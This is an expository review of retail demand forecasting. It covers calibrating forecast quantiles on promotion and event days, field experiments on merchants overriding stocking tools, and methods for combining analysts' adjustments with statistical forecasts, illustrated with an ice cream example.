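*Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for drug sales forecasting, ties a forecast's uncertainty range to the whole procedure that produces the forecast, not just to the model. Once analysts change forecasts, the model's past errors no longer describe the errors of the number the store uses, so the retailer would need to save the adjusted forecasts and calculate the range from their errors. There may be little demand for this within the company. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 forecasting experts, one of whom said that people tend to look only at the single figure and discard the bounds around it.

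Some indirect field evidence supports widening the spread. At the household goods manufacturer in the previous section, the analysts' average error was 40% larger in promotion weeks than in ordinary weeks. If errors are normal and unbiased, a 95% quantile based on ordinary weeks would cover demand in about 88% of promotion weeks. But those analysts tended to forecast too high during promotions, which would have raised the coverage. The published averages cannot show which effect was larger.

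For many products, a slightly wrong quantile makes no difference to the order. Kolassa found that stores at a European retailer could order only 168 of 929 products in single units. The most common pack size was 12. If a product comes in packs of 8, a store orders one pack whether it needs 4 units or 6. Promotions usually involve much larger quantities, so the error still changes the order after rounding. In packs of 12, the store would order 192 tubs for a quantile of 183 and 216 for a quantile of 209.

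### What a biased uplift adds

So far the analyst has had the average effect right. If the fair instead adds 70 tubs on average, the quantile of 183 covers only 64% of fair weeks, and even the quantile with the correct spread covers only 86%.

If the fair adds only 30 tubs, the analyst's forecast is 20 too high, and the quantile of 183 covers 93% of weeks. A manager who looks only at how often the store runs out will think the forecasts are nearly perfect, because the high forecast offsets a spread that is too narrow. If the manager then trains the analyst to stop overestimating fairs, coverage falls to 82% and the store runs out more often. A retailer that removes a bias from its adjusted forecasts should correct the spread at the same time.

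Cancelling also depends on every event having the same bias. If the analyst overestimates half of all fairs by 20 tubs and underestimates the other half by 20, the average bias is zero and the quantile of 183 covers about 78% of weeks.

### Asking the analyst for a range

Analysts can be asked how uncertain the uplift is, but they may underestimate that uncertainty, a bias psychologists call over-precision. According to *Human judgment*, people's prediction ranges tend to be too narrow, probably because they ignore or discount extreme cases, and the bias has been hard to remove. The chapter cites Mannes and Moore (2013) on the bias but gives no figures for how narrow sales forecasters' ranges are.

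Suppose the analyst is 90% sure that the fair will add between 20 and 80 tubs. For a normal distribution, that implies a standard deviation of 18. If the true standard deviation is 30, the range will contain the actual effect only 68% of the time. Even an overconfident range is better than treating the uplift as certain, though. Combining 18 with the ordinary spread of 20 gives a quantile of about 195, which covers 89% of fair weeks, compared with 82% if the uplift is treated as certain.

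*Human judgment* also describes making people assign probabilities to extreme outcomes, a promising remedy that Haran and colleagues tested in 2010. The ice cream example suggests why this might help. The analyst's range implies only about a 0.3% chance that the fair will add more than 100 tubs. If asked about that outcome directly, the analyst may remember a hot year when it happened and say 5%, which is what the true standard deviation of 30 implies.

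### When the availability target leaks into the forecast

Most retailers set a service level, a target for how often a product should be available. This target should be used when ordering, to determine which quantile of demand to stock. Fahimnia and colleagues tested whether it also affects people's demand forecasts, an effect they call service-level anchoring.

In an experiment, 368 people, most of them experienced forecasters, saw 30 weeks of artificial sales based on real data and forecast the next week, twice for an ordinary week and twice for a promotion. Some forecast demand for a drink with a shelf life of nine months, and others for bread with a shelf life of one day. They were asked to forecast the most likely demand and leave everything else to other departments, and they earned up to $10 for accuracy. Some were also told the retailer's service level, which was either 98.5%, a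 figure used by the retailers in the data, or 85%, the lowest the researchers had seen in the industry.

The table shows how far the average forecast was above or below the correct one.

| Service level shown | Drink, ordinary weeks | Drink, promotion weeks | Bread, ordinary weeks | Bread, promotion weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.3% | −1.2% | −0.7% | −4.6% |
| 85% | −3.9% | −2.9% | +2.0% | −5.4% |
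| 98.5% | +3.4% | +7.2% | +5.1% | +5.9% |

In ordinary weeks, seeing a 98.5% target rather than none raised forecasts by 3.7 percentage points for the drink and 5.8 for bread. The promotion made this effect 4.7 points stronger for both products, bringing it to 8.4 points for the drink and 10.5 for bread.

The researchers had expected smaller increases for bread, because unsold bread goes to waste the next day. They found no convincing evidence of this, and the increases were if anything slightly larger. Experience did little to reduce the bias. People with one to five years in the industry were more biased than those with none, while those with over five years did about as well as new graduates.

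The 85% target had no significant effect on forecasts overall, and promotion forecasts came out too low. This result is harder to explain, because if people simply drift towards a high part of the demand distribution, an 85% target should also raise their forecasts, though by less. Fahimnia and colleagues suggest that participants took a low target as a sign of a weak retailer whose promotions would fail. If so, some of the effect of the 98.5% target may also come from what people infer about the retailer, and "anchoring" describes only part of that effect.

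Participants also made their forecasts without a system forecast to adjust, so the size of the effect may differ in a company where analysts have one. If the effect were the same size, an analyst forecasting the fair would say 161 tubs instead of 150. With the spread left at 20, the quantile would be 194 tubs and cover 89% of weeks, so the leaked target would make up for about half of the missing uncertainty. If the ordering software used the correct spread, the store would stock 220 tubs and cover 97% of weeks, because the order would include part of the safety margin twice.

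### Checking event days separately

A retailer can check calibration on event days by counting how often demand stayed at or below the quantile that was in place when the store placed each order, with event days and ordinary days counted separately. A single figure for all days can hide poor coverage on event days. If one day in ten has an event, and the 95% quantile covers 82% of event days and 95% of the others, overall coverage is still 93.7%. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) similarly warns that, for electricity, good overall coverage does not guarantee good coverage at extreme temperatures or high demand.

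Stock-outs can make this check worthless. If the store stocks exactly the stated quantile of 183 tubs, it can never sell more than that, so comparing sales with the quantile will show 100% coverage however bad the forecast was. The retailer should count the weeks with stock-outs. When the store stocked less than the quantile, a stock-out does not reveal whether demand would have exceeded it. *A Deep Learning Framework for Quantile Demand Forecasting in E-commerce* (2026) describes dividing each such case between the possible ranges of demand according to the forecast's own probabilities. Suppose the stated quantile is 209 and the store sold out at 183. Under that forecast, demand above 183 has a 72% chance of being below 209, so the week counts as 0.72 of a success. This is reasonable but lenient, because the probabilities come from the forecast being checked, which may be too narrow.

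A bigger problem is the small number of events. Two years of data might contain four promotions of the tub. If the true coverage is 82%, there is still a 45% chance that the store doesn't run out in any of them. With 20 events, a well-calibrated 95% quantile fails four or more times in less than 2% of cases, so four failures are a good reason to suspect that coverage is below 95%. But if the true coverage is 82%, there is only about a 50% chance of seeing four or more failures.

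Pooling many products helps less than it seems to, because they share the same weather, shoppers and holidays. Suppose a retailer checks 500 products in one Easter week, and the correlation between any two products' failures is 0.1. The 500 results then provide about as much information as 10 independent ones. *Conformal Coverage of Time Series* (2026) makes the same point about time, using a year of hourly electricity demand in New England. When neighbouring hours are related, coverage can stray further from its target by chance than it would if the hours were independent.

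Having few past events also limits how well the stated uncertainty can be corrected. Conformal prediction sets a range from the size of past errors, and a variant described in *pintervals* (2026), a software package, does so separately for each group, such as event days and ordinary days. A 95% upper limit with the method's usual guarantee needs at least 19 past cases in each group, and with exactly 19 the limit is the largest error so far in that group.

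Coverage counts a miss by one tub the same as a miss by 80, and a retailer could reach 95% by setting a very high quantile on 19 days and zero on the twentieth. Quantile loss, also called pinball loss, avoids both problems. In the fair example, its average is 7.4 for the correct quantile of 209 and 10.4 for 183, or 39% more. Quantile loss works best for comparing two quantiles on the same events, such as those from before and after an adjustment. A high loss alone could mean a biased forecast, a wrong spread or an unpredictable event. With few events, one large miss can decide the comparison, since demand 60 tubs above a 95% quantile scores 114.

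### Are current models calibrated on event days?

The uncertainty half of the M5 competition, held in 2020, was the first large public test of retail quantile forecasts. Entrants forecast nine quantiles of sales for each of 42,840 Walmart series, ranging from single products in single stores to the company total. The organisers ranked the entrants by a scaled quantile loss (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2022, *The M5 uncertainty competition*).

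Kolassa later tried a very simple forecast on the same data: the quantiles of each series' entire past sales. Its loss was competitive with the top 50 entries for single products in single stores, but it did poorly at higher levels of aggregation. The result is weak evidence about event days, because Walmart seldom relies on promotions. At a chain with regular deals, past sales from mostly ordinary weeks would probably be a much worse guide to a promoted week.

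Newer models look well calibrated when researchers pool all their forecasts. Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Accuracy* that five time-series foundation models were better calibrated than two baseline models and tended not to be systematically over- or underconfident. Meyer and colleagues report that their model t0's pooled coverage was within 1.4 percentage points of the stated level at all 11 levels they checked.

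Pooling forecasts can hide large errors that cancel out. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested 14 models on 55 data sets from many fields. For Chronos-2, the average gap between stated and observed coverage was 6.4 percentage points with all forecasts pooled, 9.2 with each step of the horizon scored separately, and 12.3 with forecasts also grouped by predicted value. Grouping by predicted value is the closest to an event-day check, since a model given a promotion as an input predicts unusually high sales for it. A small version of another model, Moirai, looked well calibrated overall on air pollution data, but when it predicted a pollution peak, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile.

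Recalibration corrects the stated levels using past results. If a model's 95% quantile has covered only 90% of outcomes, the retailer relabels it as the 90% quantile. On one set of Seattle traffic data, this raised the coverage of Chronos-2's 90% ranges from 77% to 91%. Across all models, it cut the pooled error by 37% but reduced the error grouped by predicted value by only 15%, because it applies the same correction to every forecast. If a retailer's quantiles are too high on ordinary days and too low on event days, relabelling them all in the same way cannot fix both.

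For retail, Iyer and Dabbeeru built ranges from each model's past errors. For single products in single stores, the 80% ranges covered 79% of sales on average, though coverage varied from 71% to 94% between data sets for the average of their two tuned models. The highest figure came from Walmart, where more than half of the daily sales figures were zero and a range that starts at zero covers those days automatically. Only about 82% of sales fell below the 90% quantile, the upper end of the range, which matters most for stock. At store level, the 80% ranges covered 65 to 68% of sales. They report accuracy separately for price-cut weeks but coverage only for all weeks together, so it is not possible to tell from their results whether the ranges achieve their stated coverage during promotions.

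*TAT* (2025), which presents a forecasting model for a large online retailer, comes closer. It scores the 50% and 90% quantiles separately on two big yearly promotions, using forecasts made a set number of weeks before each one. The score is quantile loss, which can show that one model's 90% quantile is better than another's but not whether demand stayed below it 90% of the time.

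## Does analyst discretion raise or lower profit?

Adjustments have a mixed record on accuracy, but retailers care more about profit. Two field experiments in car-parts retailing measured how adjustments affect it. Merchants who overruled a stocking tool cut profit by 5.77% in the first experiment, while those who changed the forecast behind the stocking decision raised it by 4.92% in the second. These results are easier to reconcile because merchants did well with new products in both trials, and nearly all the gain in the second came from the products that earned the most.

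### Two trials with car parts

A car has about 30,000 parts, and most of them fit no other model, so any one part sells rarely in any one store. Auto parts stock turns over only about once a year, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). But a missing part usually means a lost sale, because a driver whose car has broken down will not wait for a back order. The main decision is which parts each store should carry. At one chain described in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, a typical store has room for about 25,000 of nearly half a million parts.

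The earlier trial is Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (2020). The retailer had built a tool that forecast demand for each part in each store from local car registrations, weather and sales history, and flagged weak sellers for removal. Merchants rejected more than half of its recommendations. To test these decisions, the researchers spent 12 months ignoring the overrides in a random selection of stores and letting them stand in others. The trial involved over 30,000 parts, but the random assignment covered only the 4,400 or so flagged in at least 30 stores. For each of these, about 15% of the stores followed the tool.

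Overall, profit was 5.77% lower where the merchants' decisions were followed. For parts new to the market (the growth stage), it was more than 23% higher, but the vast majority of parts were mature or declining, and profit on those was lower. The overall loss is less certain than the gain on new parts, since it was significant only at the 10% level in several robustness checks.

Merchants had an advantage over the tool when parts were new. While a car is under warranty, its owner goes to a dealership for repairs, and the dealership buys parts from the original manufacturer. The manufacturer therefore sees which parts are failing before the retailer has sold any. Merchants told the researchers that they often exchanged such information with suppliers, in conversations the tool had no access to.

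In the later trial, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) assigned products to one of two groups. In the "automation" group, an inventory algorithm used the system's demand forecast unchanged. In the "augmentation" group, merchants could change the forecast before the algorithm used it to calculate stock. The paper's *Web Appendix* lists 17,476 products, 24 merchants and 96 suppliers. The average product was under review in about 26 stores, and the algorithm added it to 5 and removed it from 21.

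| | Kesavan and Kushwaha | Kesavan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What merchants could change | The recommendation to remove a part from a store | The demand forecast used by the algorithm |
| What the researchers assigned | Stores, separately for each part | Products |
| Products | About 4,400, all flagged as weak sellers | 17,476 |
| Effect of merchants on profit | −5.77% | +4.92% |

The two groups in the later trial were similar in margins, stock, supplier size and share of new products. The largest difference was in markup, which was slightly higher in the augmentation group (t = 1.92, just short of significance at the 5% level). The gain remained significant when the researchers trimmed extreme profits or changed the assumed cost of holding stock.

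### The products that supplied the gain

Kesavan and colleagues ranked the products by total gross margin, which is the previous year's unit sales times the margin per unit, and split them into tenths. The high-margin and low-margin halves had almost the same margin per unit and differed mainly in how many units they sold.

| Products by gross margin | Share of all gross margin | Share of the net gain from merchants |
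|---|---|---|
| Highest tenth | 61.7% | 66.2% |
| Second tenth | 21.0% | 31.1% |
| Third tenth | 8.5% | 9.5% |
| Fourth to sixth | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Seventh to ninth | 2.5% | −9.7% |
| Lowest tenth | 0.2% | 0.6% |

(The last column follows from the appendix's estimates for each tenth.)

The top two tenths supplied 97.3% of the net gain, but they also held about 83% of the gross margin, which explains much of this concentration. More surprisingly, merchants lowered profit in the seventh to ninth tenths. The losses were significant at the 5% level in two of these groups and at the 10% level in the third, and together they equalled about 10% of the net gain. A retailer that limited review to its best sellers might therefore earn slightly more and save merchants a lot of work. However, the three groups with losses were singled out after the results were known, so another trial might find smaller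 losses or none.

New products benefited even more per product. In a regression that controlled for margin and supplier size, the profit gain from merchants' involvement was 0.46 standard deviations larger for new products. But only 521 of the 17,476 products were new, and the appendix's group averages imply that automation handled only about 80 of those, so the exact size of this effect is doubtful.

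### Why the two results have opposite signs

One possible reason is that some merchants overrode the software's recommendations while others overrode its forecasts. Suppose a supermarket's freezer space costs £30 a year per flavour, and each tub of pistachio ice cream earns £2. The software expects to sell 12 tubs a year in one store, which would earn £24, so it recommends dropping the flavour. The analyst expects to sell 14. An analyst who can only accept or reject the recommendation may well reject it because the forecast seems low. If the analyst instead changes the forecast to 14, the software will still drop the flavour, because £28 is less than £30. If the analyst has good evidence for sales of 25 tubs, the flavour stays either way. Changing the forecast therefore lets an analyst with strong evidence alter the decision, but prevents mild optimism from doing so.

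This is plausible, but neither trial tested it, because neither compared the two kinds of override on the same products. The trials also covered different kinds of products. The tool had rated every part in the earlier trial a weak seller, and an override meant keeping the part, so merchants had no chance to spot poor products the tool had missed. If those parts resembled the lower tenths of the later trial, where merchants made no difference or did harm, the two results are consistent.

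The match is imperfect because a part can sell badly in the stores where the tool flags it but well across the chain, and because most of the stocking changes in the later trial were also removals. Still, the share of new products is unlikely to explain the difference, since it was only 3% in the trial where merchants did well.

Incentives are a weaker explanation. FM magazine describes research by Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole on stocking decisions at a car-parts retailer, where managers overrode the model about 48% of the time. The researchers judged that 38% of all decisions were overrides that the managers probably should not have made. Some of the chain's stores belonged to independent owners, who watched their cash closely and suspected the model was a sales ploy. When managers overrode the model, they cut stock 7% of the time for company stores and 37% of the time for independent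 stores, where they often left out parts that would probably have sold.

Pressure from other people can make an override worse. But that pressure led managers to stock too little, while merchants in the 2020 trial lost money by keeping too much stock. The two trials may also share a retailer, since George Mason University reported in 2021 that Kesavan and Kushwaha were working on further experiments with the same company. If so, the merchants probably had similar incentives in both.

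### When an adjustment removes more error than it adds

The later trial also recorded forecasts before and after the merchants changed them. Kesavan and colleagues used these to work out how good an adjustment has to be before it helps. Let e be the system's error (forecast minus demand) and a the merchant's adjustment. The error after the adjustment is e + a, and its variance is

var(e + a) = var(e) + var(a) + 2 cov(e, a).

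The second term is always positive, because changing a forecast by varying amounts adds variation of its own. The third is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The adjustments reduce the error variance only if the third term outweighs the second, which means

cov(e, a) < −½ var(a).

This condition is hard to meet. Suppose the ice cream forecast is always 10 tubs too high or 10 too low, equally often, and the analyst always moves it by 10. A move in the right direction removes the error, while a move in the wrong direction doubles it to 20 tubs and quadruples the squared error. An analyst who picks the right direction three times out of four therefore only breaks even on average squared error. With moves of 5 tubs, the break-even rate falls to five times out of eight. An analyst with real information can still make the forecasts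 worse by adjusting them too much.

The merchants cleared this bar easily. Their adjustments had a variance of 2,361.16, so the covariance had to be below −1,180.58. It was −2,064.82. The net change in the error variance was

2,361.16 − 2 × 2,064.82 = −1,768.48.

Dividing the covariance by the variance of the adjustments gives −0.87. For every 10 units by which merchants moved a forecast, the system had on average been wrong by 8.7 units in the direction they were correcting, which is above the break-even figure of 5. Shrinking every adjustment by an eighth would have reduced the error variance by only about 37 more.

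The analysts were not just correcting a steady bias, which could improve a forecast without any private information. Their average adjustment was only 0.32 units, compared with a standard deviation of 48.6. A more serious concern is that a store can sell a part only if it carries it, so raising a forecast can help create the sales that seem to justify the increase. The profit comparison is less affected by this problem because it compares separate groups of products.

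### Better profit without better average accuracy

For established products, letting merchants change forecasts made no difference to accuracy on average. The mean squared error per store was 2.26 under automation and 2.25 with merchants. Yet merchants raised profit on the high-margin half of these products by 0.12 standard deviations and had no significant effect on the rest.

Among high-margin established products, the mean squared error was 0.55 lower with merchants, and among low-margin ones it was 0.53 higher, although the first difference was significant only at the 10% level and the second was not significant. These differences cancel out in an average that counts every product equally, but not in total profit, because a better forecast for a product that sells in large numbers adds more profit than an equal deterioration takes away on one that hardly sells. Merchants also changed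 the forecasts of high-margin products more, by 16.7% on average against 12.9% for low-margin ones. They may have taken more care where more money was at stake, or suppliers may have told them more about those products.

Profit also depends on how much each error costs. In the earlier ice cream example, a missed sale cost £1.90 and a leftover tub 10p. If the store orders exactly what the forecast says, a forecast 5 tubs too low costs £9.50 and one 8 tubs too high costs 80p, even though the low forecast is more accurate. Software that orders the right quantile removes most of the advantage of forecasting too high, because it already allows for the unequal costs.

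Some improvements in accuracy don't change a store's order, because the order has to be rounded to whole packs. *Optimising forecasting models for inventory planning* points out that forecast errors often do not affect stock results linearly, and proposes choosing a model's settings by their effect on stock instead of by accuracy. Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025), in *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, examined the link in the Walmart data from the M5 competition, using the costs of holding stock, placing orders and losing sales. They note that the link may often be weak and depends on the products, the ordering policy and the costs involved.

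### Orders that store managers move

A store manager may have a good reason, unrelated to demand, to change an order. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied 19,417 product-store combinations in five supermarkets of one chain. An automated system proposed the orders, and managers consistently moved some of them from peak days to earlier, quieter days.

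Suppose the system orders 60 tubs of ice cream to arrive on Saturday, when the store will sell them. The manager agrees with the forecast but has the tubs delivered on Thursday, because the staff are needed at the tills on Saturday. Comparing each day's delivery with that day's sales would still show an error of 60 tubs on Thursday and another on Saturday.

The pattern of changes suggested that managers were allowing for the work of handling deliveries and the extra sales from fuller shelves, both of which the system left out. Pack size, shelf space and uncertain demand all helped to explain which orders they moved. Van Donselaar and colleagues then built a method that learned from these changes and applied them automatically. It spread the work more evenly than the managers did, with a similar amount of stock. The managers were correcting a real gap in the system, but the company did not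 need them to do so by hand every day.

Managers' discretion also has a cost. In *Decentralized Decision-Making in Retail Chains*, Aguirregabiria and Guiton (2022) tried to estimate it for the Liquor Control Board of Ontario. Managers of its 634 stores decided when and how much to reorder, and part of their pay depended on their store's performance. Head office suggested order quantities, but based them on week-old sales data. The researchers used two years of daily data to estimate what each manager seemed to think it cost to hold stock, place orders and run out, then simulated what would happen if head office placed the orders.

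Centralising would have raised annual profit by 0.4%, or about 6.8 million Canadian dollars. Head office would lose the managers' fresher information but save on stock and ordering costs, which were 25.5% higher on average under the managers (6.3% in the median store). The effect of the managers' control varied widely, from lowering profit by 3.5% at the 10th percentile of stores to raising it by 3.3% at the 90th. The calculation counts as a mistake any difference between managers that isn't explained by store size, location and similar features. If some of those differences came from managers' accurate knowledge of their own store's costs, the gain would be smaller, so 0.4% is an upper limit.

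### From car parts to groceries, holidays and weather

Neither 5.77% nor 4.92% is a good estimate for a supermarket. Car parts sell so rarely that a system has little sales history for each store, while a popular ice cream provides new data every day. Overstocked brake parts can still sell next year, but strawberries spoil. Drivers need a part that fits their car, whereas a shopper may buy chocolate ice cream if vanilla is sold out. The merchants in both trials were also deciding which stores should carry a product, not how much to send for one weekend.

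The finding about new products is more likely to carry over, but only where analysts have a source of information like the merchants' suppliers. In the Chinese trial, Revilla and colleagues found that full intervention by analysts made forecasts for new products much worse. Analysts, like the system, have little data on a new product unless someone gives them information. A grocery buyer might learn from a manufacturer that a new flavour has sold out in test shops, or that a television campaign starts in May. Even managers who have such knowledge may not concentrate their overrides where they have it. In the research that FM magazine describes, the odds of an override were only 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one.

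Holidays fit this pattern only in part. Dayton Steele, a co-author of the 2025 trial, argues in the University of Minnesota's *How AI impacts holiday shopping supply chains* that people still matter in the holiday season because systems lack data on new products, such as the year's most wanted toy, and because vendors give managers information that models lack. His argument applies to new products sold at Christmas. The store has sold mince pies every December for years, so the holiday date and sales history are already in the system, and an analyst reviewing the forecast is in a similar position to a merchant reviewing a mature part.

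Analysts have even less of an advantage with weather, because suppliers have no better information than the weather service, and a system can use the same forecast as the analyst. Local knowledge can still help, for example if the analyst knows that the school fair will move indoors when it rains. Neither car-parts trial tested such adjustments, which last a few days and affect a few products in one store.

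## How can an analyst's knowledge be put into a forecast by rule?

Retailers can restrict the changes analysts make to forecasts, correct those changes afterwards, or ask analysts only to report coming events and have a statistical model estimate the effects. The third approach has the best test results. At one large retailer, it would have cut forecast errors by about 8% compared with the planners' own changes, although part of that gain probably came from repairing the system's forecasts. Banning small changes did not improve accuracy.

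Many companies use analysts' judgement without a rule. A US patent application, *Collaborative Human-Machine Learning System* (2025), cites a survey of more than 240 firms in which 45% of respondents changed the system's forecast by hand. Another 24% averaged it with a judgemental forecast, and 15% automatically corrected judgemental forecasts for past bias. Most of the rest relied on judgement alone.

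### Written reasons and limits on small changes

The lightest rule is to make analysts write down why they are changing a forecast. In Goodwin's experiment from 2000, this more than halved needless changes. *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems* (Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues, 2011) reports that it did not discourage useful changes, and that even the question "Do you wish to make an adjustment?" reduced needless ones. An analyst who is reacting to a bump in the sales graph has to invent a reason, while one who has heard about a road closure can type that in a few seconds.

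Reasons are more useful later if analysts pick them from a fixed list. Fildes and colleagues recommend such a list in their working paper on four British-based companies, and they also recommend that analysts enter the effect of each influence separately. If an analyst enters 75 tubs for a price cut and 50 for a display, a colleague can see that the model already includes the display. Someone also has to read the reasons afterwards. None of the four companies reviewed why adjustments had gone in the wrong direction, and at the three manufacturers the mistake tended to recur. After a wrong-direction adjustment, 43% of upward changes in the next period were also in the wrong direction, compared with 34% of all upward changes.

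Small changes to a forecast seldom improve it, so a company might block them. Goodwin and colleagues tested this with people who made 41 monthly demand forecasts for a product, nine of them for months with a promotion. For one group, the software blocked changes below a threshold, which it set by comparing the noise in sales with the size of past promotion effects. A second group received advice to adjust forecasts only for promotion months, and a control group had no restriction or advice.

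The ban reduced needless changes, but it also deterred some useful ones and encouraged others that were far too large, which made the forecasts less accurate. The group given advice often ignored it and, surprisingly, found it less acceptable than the other group found the ban.

A ban on small adjustments would not have helped the four companies, even if their analysts had accepted it. Fildes and colleagues calculated what would have happened without the smaller half of all adjustments. At the manufacturers, the MAPE would have risen from 42.5% to 45.1% for increases and from 29.8% to 36.0% for decreases, because many of the small decreases were in the right direction. Making fewer small changes would probably save time but bring no other benefit. At the pharmaceutical company, half of the successful adjustments improved accuracy by less than 0.37%.

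### A shared calendar of events

A model can use an analyst's written reason only if it is recorded in a form the model can take as input. A retailer can do this by keeping a shared calendar in which every event has the same fields. The entry below is an invented example.

| Field | Example | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Type, from a fixed list | School fair | Three names for one kind of event |
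| Stores and products | Store 12, all ice cream | Marking products the event does not affect |
| Start and end | Saturday 13 June | Mixing the event with the days around it |
| Planned size | 400 visitors | Averaging small fairs with large ones |
| Date of entry | Monday 1 June | Testing a model with flags it would not have had |
| Already in the model? | No | Counting the event twice |

The date of entry also lets the modeller avoid bias from selective logging by estimating the uplift only from events entered beforehand, which nobody can have chosen for their high sales. Events that analysts add afterwards are still useful for cleaning the baseline. If an organiser cancels or moves an event, the old entry should stay in the record, since the forecast used it.

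The retailer in the patent application had a fixed list of ten reasons for adjusting a forecast, including weather, discounts and the opening of a new store. Planners could add another reason, but the company found these additions too vague to use. The list also mixed events with faults in the company's own systems, such as "phantom inventory", which is stock that exists in the records but not in the store. This was the second most common reason, and planners raised the forecast every time they gave it, presumably to make the ordering system send more. The stock record needed correcting, and raising the forecast instead leaves a false forecast on file for a later model to learn from.

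Some private information is ordinary data held by another company. In *A collaborative analytics framework for artificial intelligence-based demand forecasting in supply chains*, Weisz, Herold and colleagues (2026) studied a snack manufacturer and a large Central European grocery chain that agreed to share data on 87 products over 36 months. The researchers trained one gradient-boosted model on the manufacturer's deliveries to the chain's warehouses and another on the warehouses' deliveries to stores. Both models also used weather, promotion and calendar data.

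Over a three-month test, the model with the retailer's data had a total absolute error 21% lower than the model without it (95% confidence interval 4% to 36%) when both were scored against the same demand figures. It was not clearly better than the manufacturer's older statistical forecast, and two members of the research team worked for the firm that built the models. No planner changed any of these forecasts, so the study cannot show how a planner's phone call to the retailer would have affected their accuracy. It suggests that a manufacturer should ask the retailer for data before relying on analysts' guesses.

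### Comparable events and fewer products

Once an event is in the calendar, someone still has to estimate its effect on sales. Fildes and Goodwin recommend software that lets the forecaster look up similar past promotions, and they helped to design one such system. People given one comparable event tend to copy its sales and ignore the baseline, so a better design would show every matching event and give each uplift as a multiple of normal sales.

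Suppose six past fairs multiplied ice cream sales by 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.6. The average is 1.3, so the forecast for a store that normally sells 100 tubs is 130. An analyst who wants to enter 200 can see that even the highest of the six multipliers would give only 160. The list also gives a rough idea of the spread, which the store needs to estimate its quantile.

Past events are only a partial guide to the effect of a new one. In the experiment by Goodwin and colleagues, the average effect of the similar promotions shown on screen had a correlation of 0.74 with the effect of the new promotion, so it accounted for about 55% of the variation between promotions (0.74² ≈ 0.55). The effects were simulated, with sizes roughly in line with a study of ketchup and yogurt promotions, so the correlation at a real retailer may be higher or lower.

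Analysts also need time to look things up. Fildes and Goodwin advise companies to review their most important products first. At the national retailer, cutting each forecaster's load from about 520 adjustments a week to 100 would have raised the time for each adjustment from under five minutes to 24. In the car-parts trial, nearly all the profit from merchants' changes came from the top fifth of products by margin, which also supports this advice.

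Forecasts can also be chosen for review by criteria other than importance. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, reports that managers' overrides helped when a product had little history or its market was uncertain, and did harm when other people put pressure on the managers. But in the Chinese trial, analysts made forecasts for new products much worse, so a short history justifies a review only if the analyst has relevant information. Goodwin and colleagues cite another rule, from a study by Willemain, that adjusting is likely to help when repeating the latest figure is more accurate than the statistical forecast. That is a good sign that the system is missing something, although it may be better to improve the system than to adjust its forecasts.

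### Averaging the model and the analyst

The oldest formula for combining a model's forecast with a manager's is to give each half the weight. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, compared models, managers and combinations of both in five business forecasting situations. A combination forecast best in all five, raising R², the share of variance explained, by an average of 0.09 over the better of the two inputs. This was a 16% increase, so R² must have risen from about 0.56 to 0.65, which would reduce the typical error by about 11%.

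Blattberg and Hoch called equal weighting "a nonoptimal but pragmatic solution". The company doesn't have to estimate weights, and managers keep a good deal of control. The method works best if the manager forecasts without seeing the model's figure, because the manager's and model's errors are then less likely to coincide. Most analysts see the system's forecast first and then change it, so averaging only halves each change. If the system forecasts 100 tubs and the analyst raises this to 150, the average is 125, whether the analyst added the 50 because of a reliable phone call or out of optimism.

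Fildes and colleagues tested this on the four companies' data. They estimated their rules on roughly the first 80% of the period and scored them on the rest. The table gives the MAPE for the later part. Its last row shows a further method, which the next section explains.

| | Manufacturers, increases | Manufacturers, decreases | Retailer, increases | Retailer, decreases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | 32.3% | 52.6% | 30.3% | 35.2% |
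| Analysts | 42.5% | 29.8% | 47.7% | 23.6% |
| Average of the two | 38.1% | 49.3% | 38.5% | 27.8% |
| Weights from a regression | 32.9% | 28.6% | 27.4% | 18.9% |

Averaging reduced the damage from increases, which were often far too large. It made the retailer's decreases less accurate because it halved changes that had been good. The 49.3% error for the manufacturers looks wrong, because the error of an average cannot exceed the average of the two errors (41.2%) unless the figures cover different forecasts.

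Fixed weights also take no account of whether the analyst has useful information that week. In an ordinary week, the model might forecast 100 tubs and the analyst, who has noticed a recent rise, 120. If demand is 100, the average is 10 too high. In the week of the fair, the model still forecasts 100 and the analyst correctly forecasts 150, so the average is 25 too low. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that people make the same mistake in their heads, giving the algorithm's advice the same weight whether or not they have valuable information of their own.

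### Correcting an analyst's habitual bias

If an analyst is always too optimistic, the retailer can estimate by how much and take it off. The standard method, known as Theil's correction, starts with a regression of past demand on the analyst's past forecasts, as *Human judgment* explains:

demand = a₀ + a₁ × forecast + error.

The retailer then puts each new forecast through the same line:

corrected forecast = a₀ + a₁ × new forecast.

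Suppose the analyst forecast 120, 200 and 280 tubs for three promotions, and demand was 116, 180 and 244. The regression gives a₀ = 20 and a₁ = 0.8. Real data would scatter around the line, and three points would be far too few. A new forecast of 300 is corrected to 20 + 0.8 × 300 = 260. Subtracting the average past error of 20 tubs would give 280, removing only half of the expected 40-tub excess, because this analyst exaggerates more when forecasting large numbers.

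Theil's correction treats the analyst's forecast as a single number, although part of it came from the system. The last row of the table comes from a regression that separates the two parts:

corrected forecast = λ₁ × system forecast + λ₂ × adjustment.

If the system forecast has a weight (λ₁) of 1 and the analyst's adjustment has a weight (λ₂) of 0.6, a system forecast of 100 that the analyst raised to 150 becomes 130. Fildes and colleagues estimated separate weights for increases and decreases.

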